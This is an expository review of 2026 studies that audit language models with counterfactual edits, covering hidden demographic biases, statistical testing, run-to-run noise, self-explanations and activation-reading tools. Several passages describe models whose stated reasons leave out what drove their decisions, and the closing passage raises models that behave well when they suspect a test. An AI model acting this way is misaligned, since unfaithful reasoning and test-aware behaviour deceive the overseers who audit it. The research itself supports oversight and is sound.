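Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, describe a program that proposes features, edits them and tests the results without human help. It looks for "unverbalized biases", which are features that shift a model's decisions although the model doesn't cite them in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. There were three tasks:

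- deciding whether to interview a job applicant, with 1,336 CVs
- deciding whether to approve a loan, with 2,500 synthetic applications
- deciding whether to admit a student to university, with 1,500 synthetic applications

The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). All came out in 2025, and stronger models have come out since.

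The program first sorts a task's inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. Another language model is given these 30 texts and generates a list of concepts that might influence a decision. For each concept, it writes one instruction for making it more prominent and one for removing or reversing it. This model isn't given the decisions of the model under test, so its concepts can't be chosen to fit the results. Another model then follows the instructions to write two versions of each application. If the concept is religion, the versions might differ only in a sentence about the applicant's faith.

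A judge, also a language model, then rates up to 100 pairs per concept on how cleanly they isolate it. The program drops the concept unless at least 75% of the pairs get one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. This removed 235 of 556 concepts, including 167 of the 257 for hiring. Longer CVs, for example, also listed more achievements, and an edit meant to change a school's prestige replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a two-year degree from a community college. One test of age changed the length of people's careers so much that none of its pairs was acceptable. The filter prevents misleading results, but features that are hard to separate from others go untested. It is also imperfect, since a human who rated 75 of the pairs came within one point of the judge on 80% of them.

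Two more filters remove concepts that the model openly cites in more than 30% of its responses. One checks responses to the original applications, and the other checks responses to pairs with opposite decisions.

These filters suit a search for hidden influences, but they also remove some of the largest effects. In the hiring task, better English raised the interview rate by 21.5 percentage points in one test, and living in the same city as the job raised it by 20. The list of biases excludes both features because the models mentioned them. An auditor who wants to know which features a model uses should look at the discarded concepts too.

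### Flips in both directions

Arcuschin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 2,500 loan applications. Among other effects, they report that it approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an applicant belonged to a minority religion than when the same applicant belonged to a majority one.

An application is a discordant pair if its two versions receive opposite decisions. Suppose, with invented counts, that the model approves only the minority version of 224 applications and only the majority version of 131. The other 2,145 get the same decision both times. The approval rate is then higher for the minority versions by (224 − 131) / 2,500, or 3.7 percentage points.

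Altogether, 355 decisions (14%) flip. Of these, 262, or about three quarters, leave the approval rate unchanged because 131 flips in each direction cancel out.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, asks whether the split between the two directions is too uneven to be chance. It ignores the pairs with matching decisions. If religion made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With 355 tosses, we would expect about 177.5 heads, with a standard deviation of 9.4, so 224 is almost five standard deviations too many. With b and c for the two counts, the test statistic is

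(b − c)² / (b + c) = 93² / 355 ≈ 24.4

A value this high would occur by chance about once in a million, close to the probability that Arcuschin and colleagues report for religion. The strength of the evidence depends on how many flips cancel out as well as on the difference. If the counts were 546 and 453, approval rates would still differ by 3.7 points, but such a split would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

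A chance of three in a thousand isn't convincing if the program runs many tests. For Claude Sonnet 4, 84 loan concepts reached this stage. If none of them had any effect, a threshold of 5% would still flag about four. The program therefore uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 0.0006 and keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 84 to at most 5%. The program makes this correction separately for each of the 21 combinations of model and task, so the expected number of false alarms across the whole study is at most about one.

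To save money, the program starts with about 200 applications per concept and adds more in stages. Checking the results repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm, so the threshold is much stricter early on. At each stage it is

2 · (1 − Φ(z / √t))

where t is the share of the applications used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard deviations required at the end. A final threshold of 0.0006 corresponds to a z of about 3.43. Halfway through, the result must have a probability of only about one in a million. The program also abandons a concept if simulations give it less than a 1% chance of reaching significance.

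Stopping early reduced the number of pairs by about 40% and the total cost from roughly $7,500 to $5,000, or about $97 per reported effect.

### What the seven models responded to

The program reported 52 effects, which ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. These are some of the larger ones:

| Task | Model | Favoured version | Rise in approvals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
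| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethnic minority | 6.0 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Fluent English | 4.8 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 |
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Woman | 5.1 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Spanish speaker | 4.0 |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Woman | 6.0 |
| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | Name not typical of white Americans | 5.8 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training meant to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. The total also counts some findings more than once. For instance, GPT-4.1's six effects in hiring came from three ways of changing gender and three ways of changing race.

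The preference for Spanish speakers was new, and the job description didn't ask for languages. The researchers tested whether the choice of language mattered by adding fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 CVs each. Across four models, Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed it by −2.5 to 2.0 points. This suggests that the models may have responded partly to the ethnicity that Spanish implies. But none of these results was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, the model that showed the original preference.

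Grok 4.1 Fast had only three effects on the list, partly because its responses mention applicants' backgrounds more often than the other models' responses do. The filter removed some concepts even though Grok's responses mentioned them only to dismiss them, for example by describing demographic details as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A short list therefore doesn't mean that a model is less sensitive.

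The best evidence that the program works comes from a test in which the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B, either secretly or openly, to favour or reject certain applicants. The program found 34 of the 40 secret biases, got the direction right for all 34, and correctly left all 40 open ones off its list. However, the secret instructions were to always approve one kind of applicant and reject the other, so their effects were probably much larger than 3 or 4 points.

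Smaller effects are harder to reproduce. In five complete runs on loans with Gemma 3 12B, the program found an effect of gender every time, but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. In a separate experiment on hiring, the researchers had a language model rewrite the edits three times and tested each set on the same model. In one test, the advantage for women was 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. The direction of the effect never reversed for any of the nine concepts they tried, but its size evidently depended on the wording of the edits.

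### Why a third of the intervals include zero

Arcuschin and colleagues report that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero for only 35 of the 52 effects, or 67%. This is odd, because every effect had already passed a much stricter test than the 5% test that corresponds to a 95% interval.

This is probably because they used the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for two independent samples. It treats the two versions as if different people had submitted them. McNemar's test accounts for each applicant appearing in both, so differences between applicants don't add to the uncertainty.

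If the model approves about half of the applications, the method for independent samples applied to the invented counts for religion gives an interval of 0.9 to 6.5 points, while a method that accounts for the pairing gives 2.2 to 5.2. With as few as 1,000 applications and the same proportions, only the first interval would include zero.

The 67% figure therefore does not mean that a third of the effects are noise. It does reveal a discrepancy, because the published interval for religion, 0.4 to 7.0, is wider than this method can produce with 2,500 applications. The table of intervals also marks that test as having stopped early, so the result may be based on fewer applications.

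There is more reason to doubt the sizes of the effects. Arcuschin and colleagues regard them as lower bounds because their strict thresholds exclude borderline cases. But an effect is more likely to pass a strict threshold if chance has inflated its estimate, so the effects that pass will tend to look larger than they are. Testing them again on new applications would give fairer estimates.

### Flips without an edit

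The program ran each version of an application only once, with a setting that made the model choose its words partly at random, so an individual change in decision may have nothing to do with the edit. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4 refused a loan to a Caucasian janitor and treated an income of $156,564 as a possible sign of fraud. It approved the same application from an African American janitor and called the income strong. The model did favour ethnic minorities overall, but it might have approved the first version too if the researchers had run it again.

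In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's decisions differ between runs under identical conditions. They ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients and compared its yes-or-no decisions across runs. The decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

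They also worked out what this means for a counterfactual test. If the model approves the original with probability p and the edited version with probability q, the expected flip rate is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½ · [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

Half the part in square brackets is the average rate, across the two versions, at which rerunning the same version would change the answer. The edit adds only the square of its effect to this rate.

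Suppose an edit raises an applicant's chance of approval from 50% to 60%. The expected flip rate is 50%, the same as from running the original twice, so someone who looked only at the flip rate would miss the effect. But 30% of the pairs flip towards approval and only 20% towards refusal. McNemar's test can detect this imbalance with a single run of each version, since random flips are equally likely to go either way. It can still miss an edit that helps some applicants and harms as many others.

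Rerunning the unedited prompt shows how many flips to expect from chance. If 12% of loan decisions changed on a rerun, a 14% flip rate after an edit would be unremarkable, even if enough of the flips went in one direction to show an overall effect. To find out whether the edit mattered for a particular applicant, the auditor has to run both versions several times and compare the approval rates. A paraphrase control measures the combined effect of randomness and the model's reaction to any change of wording.

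With random sampling turned off, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own machines gave the same decisions in all five runs, but the decisions of a model hosted by a provider still varied. Taking the majority decision from five runs removed 39% of the disagreement in their main model. An auditor should therefore measure the noise with the same settings as in the audit.

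Some newer audits take these precautions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) compares versions generated from the same random seed, and reports how often reruns disagreed and the smallest effect it could have detected. It also uses two names for each group of patients, so that readers can distinguish a reaction to one name from a reaction to the group.

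### The parts of a prompt that cause an output

Many language models write stories or news articles, so their output contains no decision, such as an approval or refusal, for a counterfactual to flip. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) add a classifier that scores a property of the output, such as toxicity. They then look for the smallest changes to the prompt that move the score past a threshold.

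Because the output varies from run to run, the score summarises several runs. With the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", the older model GPT-2 wrote both cheerful and gloomy stories, but the average score over 100 runs was negative. Removing "horrible" made the average positive, so the word is the explanation, although some stories were still gloomy. A user who wanted almost no gloomy stories would need a different threshold, and might get a different explanation or none.

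The search replaces one word at a time with underscores, reruns the prompt several times and recalculates the score. If masking a single word changes the score enough, that word is an explanation. The search then tries combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest, until it has found five explanations or 60 seconds have passed.

The number of runs needed rises quickly. With ten runs per version, a ten-word headline takes 110 runs to test the original and each version with one word masked, and up to 450 more to test all the pairs. With 20 words and 100 runs per version, the figures are 2,100 and 19,000. For long prompts, Goethals and colleagues suggest masking whole sentences or sections first and looking for individual words afterwards.

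They tried the method on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In each of three case studies, they also checked with OLMo whether the explanations were useful for changing the output:

| Property of the output | Parts masked | Runs per version | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning news story | Words | 10 | 49.8% of stories with the 20 most influential words in the headlines, 31.4% after synonyms replaced them |
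| Toxic text | Words | 100 | 3.0% for prompts built from words in the explanations, 2.3% for words from the most toxic prompts |
| Negative story | Sentences | 10 | Average negativity of 0.28 after paraphrasing sentences in the explanations, 0.31 after paraphrasing random ones |

The political result is the most convincing because the headlines were new, and replacing "Netanyahu" with "Israeli prime minister" changes the wording but not the topic. The differences in the other two checks are small. In the toxicity check, which used 100 samples of each kind, the gap of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance.

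Goethals and colleagues describe their explanations as correct because each one identifies words that cause the output to have the property. Ten runs per version are too few to justify that confidence. Suppose that a ten-word headline leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time and that masking any single word doesn't change that rate. Each masked version still has a 17% chance of producing fewer than five right-leaning stories in ten runs, in which case the masked word would count as an explanation. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten words is 84%.

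Even a large drop after masking a word may have little to do with the word's meaning. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", OLMo's stories leaned right in eight of ten runs. When the researchers masked only the word "to", the number fell to one. Neither chance nor any political meaning of "to" is likely to explain such a large drop. The blank itself may lead the model to write a different kind of text. Hase and colleagues found this problem when they replaced words with blank symbols. Masking another unimportant word would be a sensible control.

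The search may also find nothing. If a model shows the same bias whatever the prompt, masking words won't remove it, and the cause is probably the model rather than the wording.

### Texts built from a known causal model

Nobody knows exactly how a real CV would have read if one fact about the applicant had been different. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by generating texts from a causal model, a set of equations in which some features influence others. For job applicants, gender affects education and work experience, which affect how qualified the applicant is. The equations also contain random noise, so two applicants of the same gender can have different careers. GPT-4o turns the resulting values into a personal statement, following a template and a short description of the person's interests.

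To create a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change gender, keep the noise, the template and the personal description the same, and recalculate education and experience. GPT-4o then writes the new statement with its random setting turned off. The difference between a model's predictions for the two statements is the reference answer, with which they can compare any explanation method. Their three datasets, about job applicants, diseases and violence against nurses, contain 3,247 pairs in total.

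One study compared eight methods on five models from before 2025. For individual texts, the most accurate method was matching, which finds an existing text that is similar to the original but has the new value of the feature. The best version measured similarity with a small language model trained on the same task. It correctly identified which of two changes would affect a prediction more about 74% of the time. Using counterfactuals that a language model wrote by editing the original gave the correct answer only 49% of the time, about as often as guessing.

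An earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews produced the opposite ranking. People had written its reference counterfactuals by making small edits, which language models imitate well. In the new datasets, changing gender can also change an applicant's education and career, and a language model that edits the text has to guess how. The result on these datasets is a reason to distrust language models' edits as estimates of a feature's total effect. It is much weaker evidence against using them to change a single feature, where education and career are supposed to stay the same.

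Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each model responded to a change. They added up the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities, so the score can be as high as 2. The last column shows how much the outcome itself changes under the causal model.

| Task and feature | DeBERTa-v3 | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
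| Violence: gender | 1.19 | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Violence: age | 0.76 | 0.51 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| CVs: race | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| CVs: gender | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| CVs: age | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The paper concludes that proprietary language models are much less sensitive to demographic features, probably because developers train them to be safer. The table supports this only in part. GPT-4o, the only proprietary model, had the lowest scores for gender and age in the CV task. But in the violence task, its score for race was the highest of the five models and well above the true effect. Llama-3.1, whose weights anyone can download, was less sensitive than GPT-4o to all three features in that task. The other three models, DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5, had been trained on data in which race, gender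 and age matter, so it isn't surprising that they were usually more sensitive.

The scores may be too high for all five models, because GPT-4o writes a new text for every counterfactual and may change the wording in ways unrelated to the feature. Since the score adds up absolute changes, the effects of these wording changes don't cancel out as they would in McNemar's test. Measuring the same score for paraphrases, as Yang and colleagues recommend, would show how much of the score comes from wording alone.

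## Whether explanations predict the result of a counterfactual query

When asked why it refused a loan, a language model will usually give a fluent reason, but that reason may leave out what mattered. The seven models in the last section, for example, favoured some applicants without citing the feature responsible. Nobody can look up the true reason, but a counterfactual query can test the stated one. If the stated reason is that the applicant has only just started a job, changing the application to show a longer time in the job should make approval more likely.

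Counterfactual simulatability measures how good an explanation is by how much it helps an observer predict the model's response to an edited input. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". That rule would be silly, but if the explanation is accurate, an observer can use it to predict every refusal.

An observer may predict well without any explanation, so researchers usually ask for two predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a procedure in which the observer first predicts from the original input, the model's answer and the edited input, then predicts again with the explanation added. Any improvement in accuracy is due to the explanation. The observer is usually another language model, because people are slow and expensive.

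### Explanations of yes-or-no predictions

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations dates from February 2026. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

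For GPT-5.2, observers predicted 72.5% of the answers correctly without its explanations and 82.05% with them. This gain of 9.55 points, out of a possible 27.5, gives a score of 35%. A score of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and a negative score would mean that the explanations misled the observers.

Six of the seven datasets were tables with 8 to 13 features per record. Mayne and colleagues turned each record into a short description and asked the model for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. For the edited input, they used another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features (a Hamming distance of at most two). Using existing records avoids most impossible combinations of features. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that edits one feature at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties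 who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

On average, explanations from each of the 18 models improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which corresponds to scores of 11% to 37%. The average score was highest for predictions about diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for the seventh dataset, dilemmas about self-driving cars, at 6.0%. On the dilemmas, explanations from six of the smaller models made predictions worse.

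GPT-5.2 also failed on one of these. Staying on course would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved.

In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", but some of the observers might have been wrong without them.

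They also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which they take as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the borrowed explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the original scores, so most of the benefit seems to come from reasoning about the task that many models share.

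Explanations also help by correcting a bias in the observers. Without an explanation, observers wrongly expected a different answer in 17–39% of cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to 12–20%. An auditor who uses this measure should also check how accurate an observer would be by always predicting no change.

### Edits that models propose themselves

A user can ask a model for an edit to the input that would have changed its answer, rather than for its reasons. To judge such a self-generated counterfactual, a researcher needs to know where the model's answers change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) built three small datasets that contain every combination of values for two to four features. The income dataset, for instance, combines 80 ages with 24 levels of education, for a total of 1,920 people. The researchers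 ran seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on every record, so they knew the nearest counterfactual exactly.

They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging over the features. Houses in the house-price data have one to five bedrooms, so one extra bedroom is a quarter of the range. Averaged over the four features, that gives a distance of 0.0625.

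Each model received requests for any edit that would change its answer and requests for the smallest such edit. The table averages the results over the seven models. Excess distance is how much further an edit went than the nearest counterfactual, counting only edits that worked.

| Dataset | Any edit: worked | Any edit: excess distance | Smallest edit: worked | Smallest edit: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
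| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When models could make any edit, their edits nearly always changed the answer but were much larger than necessary. On the income data, an excess of 0.13 is like changing someone's age by 20 years more than needed. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, so the user learns almost nothing about where its answer changes.

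When models had to find the smallest edit that would change the answer, most of their edits were too small to change it. Successful edits often started from records already close to the decision boundary, which helps to explain their low excess distance. On average, models found the exact nearest counterfactual 15% of the time.

A likely cause of these failures is that models don't try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces, a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 often discussed the boundary of some outside classifier and never discussed whether the edit would change its own answer. Explicitly instructing it to consider this raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, at least for the strongest models, since o3 picked the nearest of four records in all 1,000 trials of a separate test. An unstable boundary wasn't the problem either. On the income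 data, 91% of the failed edits by Llama 3.3 70B still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) had more encouraging results. It tested ten models from 2024 on classifying film reviews as positive or negative and on deciding whether one statement follows from another. Each model classified a text, made minimal changes meant to reverse its answer, and classified the new version. The table shows how often the answer changed, averaged over three styles of prompt.

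| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4% (1B) | 89% (70B) |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12% (1.5B) | 87% (72B) |
| Pairs of statements | Llama 3 | 20% (1B) | 88% (70B) |
| Pairs of statements | Qwen 2.5 | 51% (1.5B) | 94% (72B) |

Across all settings, each doubling in model size came with a rise of about 12 points, but the gains were uneven. On film reviews, the 8B Llama model did as well as the 70B one.

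These results look much better than those from 2025 because the task and the definition of a minimal edit differ, not because of model size. The 70B Llama model here changed its answer at least 82% of the time, while a 70B model from the same family did so only 10% to 25% of the time when Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit. Nobody can list every possible film review to find the nearest counterfactual, so Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes few letters but may take the review far past the point where the model's answer changes. A model can therefore make such edits reliably without being able to locate that point.

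Their results also show that a prompt can make explanations look better than they are. In one prompting style, the model first listed the words responsible for its answer and then edited only those. This style produced the edits that best matched the evidence people had marked in the text in 15 of 20 settings, but it didn't reliably change more answers. Giving the model feedback between attempts may be more useful. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) note that edits written in a single pass often fail. They got a better balance between changing the classifier's prediction and keeping edits small by letting a language model revise its edits using feedback such as the classifier's confidence.

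### Unexpected answers to ordinary prompts

The studies so far began with a task that the researchers had chosen. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead searched ordinary conversations for strange behaviour and then looked for its cause. Their program, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. **Sampling.** The program runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
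2. **Screening.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour.
3. **Investigation.** An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. **Verification.** A judge, also a language model, rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

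One prompt asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from zero up to, but not including, the first value and then adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. These are the results of that edit and several others:

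| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added on what the parameters do | 73% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |

The agent concluded that a pair of names suggesting an upper and a lower limit causes the error, and that neither name has much effect alone. This fits the figures well. But the agent also rejected the idea that the model was avoiding mention of a bug in order to seem helpful, even though asking for bugs had halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits, and don't assume that such explanations are true.

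The researchers turn edits into claims that a particular change to the prompt would make a behaviour at least 30 percentage points more or less common. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They discard anything in between, such as the 44-point drop after the request to look for bugs. The 50-point threshold guards against sampling noise. If a behaviour occurs half the time with or without an edit, two sets of 30 responses will differ by 50 points or more only about once in 7,000 comparisons.

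Investigations for the evaluation data cost about $1.90 each, not counting running the model under study. Further filters kept only claims with a concrete cause, a single change and a reproducible result. For Gemma, filtering and balancing the data left 1,294 of 4,433 claims.

### Tools that read a model's activations

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test whether three tools help an observer predict a model's behaviour. All three interpret activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Activation oracles answer questions about activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders split them into labelled features. The observer read the conversation and the claim, could use one of the tools up to five times, and then estimated the probability that the claim was true.

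The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for Gemma:

| Observer | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

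No tool improved any observer's predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. Opus did no better with more tool calls or with the filters on the claims removed.

The tools often picked up both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma looked up a video channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned, having copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the observer, which had predicted correctly without the tool, wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

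In contrast, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the same kind of tool helped agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a behaviour implanted by narrow training stands out because it shows up as a concept absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, where the observer can read it.

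A tool or explanation can also look useless because the observer ignores it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. On several datasets, observers scored above 70% with only a description of the task and the names of the classes, and adding explanations changed few of their predictions. When Poché and colleagues hid the class names, an explanation that only revealed those names beat every real method. Ignored tools can't fully account for the result with CHIVE, because the tools changed Opus's verdict on 8% to 16% of claims. Roughly as many of those changes were for the worse as for the better.

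### Models trained to predict their own responses

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own responses, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 about its own. They then tested both models on a kind of question that was not in the training data. Each prompt contained a hint, such as the user's opinion or a note that a professor favours answer B, and the model had to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer. The table gives approximate accuracy, calculated from the published error rates. For comparison, it includes Opus 4.8, which answered the same questions after reading the conversation.

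| Model | Hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hint in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hint in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training helped in all four cases, and on new claims from CHIVE both models roughly matched Opus. But the improvement doesn't seem to depend on self-knowledge. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen, trained on the claims about Llama, likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did.

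Other evidence on self-knowledge is mixed. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained on fixed descriptions of their behaviour came to describe it better than those descriptions did, even as the behaviour changed. But in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment in which models had seemed to read their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did equally well.

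Free-form explanations were less successful than yes-or-no predictions. Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations to five observers, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. Explanations from the untrained models helped none of the observers. Those from the trained models helped the weakest observers but misled the strongest with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Why the studies disagree

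Qwen3-8B's explanations scored 29% in the February 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues but didn't help observers in the CHIVE experiments, where the model ran without extended reasoning. Stronger observers do benefit less from explanations. In the February study, explanations raised accuracy by about 5 points for the two best observers and by 11 or 12 points for the other three. But in the CHIVE experiments even the weak observers gained nothing from the untrained model's explanations, so observer strength can't fully explain the difference between the two studies.

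The task probably matters more. A patient description contains about a dozen features, and an explanation that names the important ones will cover most possible edits. CHIVE's prompts are often long, and almost any phrase in them could cause the behaviour. CHIVE also selects for surprising behaviour, so the conventional reasons models tend to give are less likely to be right. When Mayne and colleagues tried their method on written questions about social stereotypes, the two models they tested scored only 9.4% and 2.9%.

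The size of the edit helps reconcile the February study with the 2025 one. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became less useful as more features differed, but even a difference in one feature could be large because they had sorted numbers into broad bands, such as ages 25 to 54 and 55 to 64. In the 2025 income data, ages went up one year at a time, and models had to find the exact point at which their answer changed.

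A model could do well on one test and badly on the other because it can name the feature that matters without being able to give the value at which its decision changes. Suppose a language model applied the rule from the earlier loan example, which required savings of $30,000, and explained that the applicant's savings were too low. An observer could predict that savings of $60,000 would lead to an approval, but the explanation would not help them predict the result for savings of $29,000 or $31,000.

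The two studies also set different standards for success. The February study counted a score of 35% as a success, although observers still got 18% of GPT-5.2's answers wrong. The 2025 study counted an edit as a failure whenever the answer stayed the same, even if the model had changed the right feature in the right direction.

### When to run the query instead

If an auditor can use the model and knows which edit to test, running the query is better than asking for an explanation because it measures the edit's effect directly. By comparison, Opus 4.8 was right about roughly 74% of the claims from CHIVE after reading the conversation. For a yes-or-no question about a short record, the query may need only one more run, or a few if the model's answers vary. That often takes less compute than generating an explanation and having a second model interpret it.

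A counterfactual query can also show that an explanation is wrong. Qwen3-8B had to pick two television programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, in all 30 responses, and cited the programme's popularity in its reasoning. After the agent moved the title to the end of the list, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses.

Explanations are still useful for deciding which edits to try. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' own explanations were unstable and often disagreed with counterfactual tests. Methods that searched for explanations by running the model repeatedly were more trustworthy but needed a lot of computation. Starting such a search from the self-explanations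 gave results of similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation.

However, possible causes may not be hard to think of. Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviours to two older Claude models, without mentioning the causes that researchers had found with a natural-language autoencoder. For every behaviour, the models named the reported cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Finding out which guess is right is harder, and a counterfactual query can do that.

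Some questions can't be tested with an edit that changes only the factor in question. For example, developers may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test, even though it never wrote that down. Making the prompt look less like a test changes the situation as well as the suspicion. Explanations and activation-reading tools may then be the only evidence available. Their poor record on CHIVE's claims, where the right answer was known, is a reason to treat them with caution.
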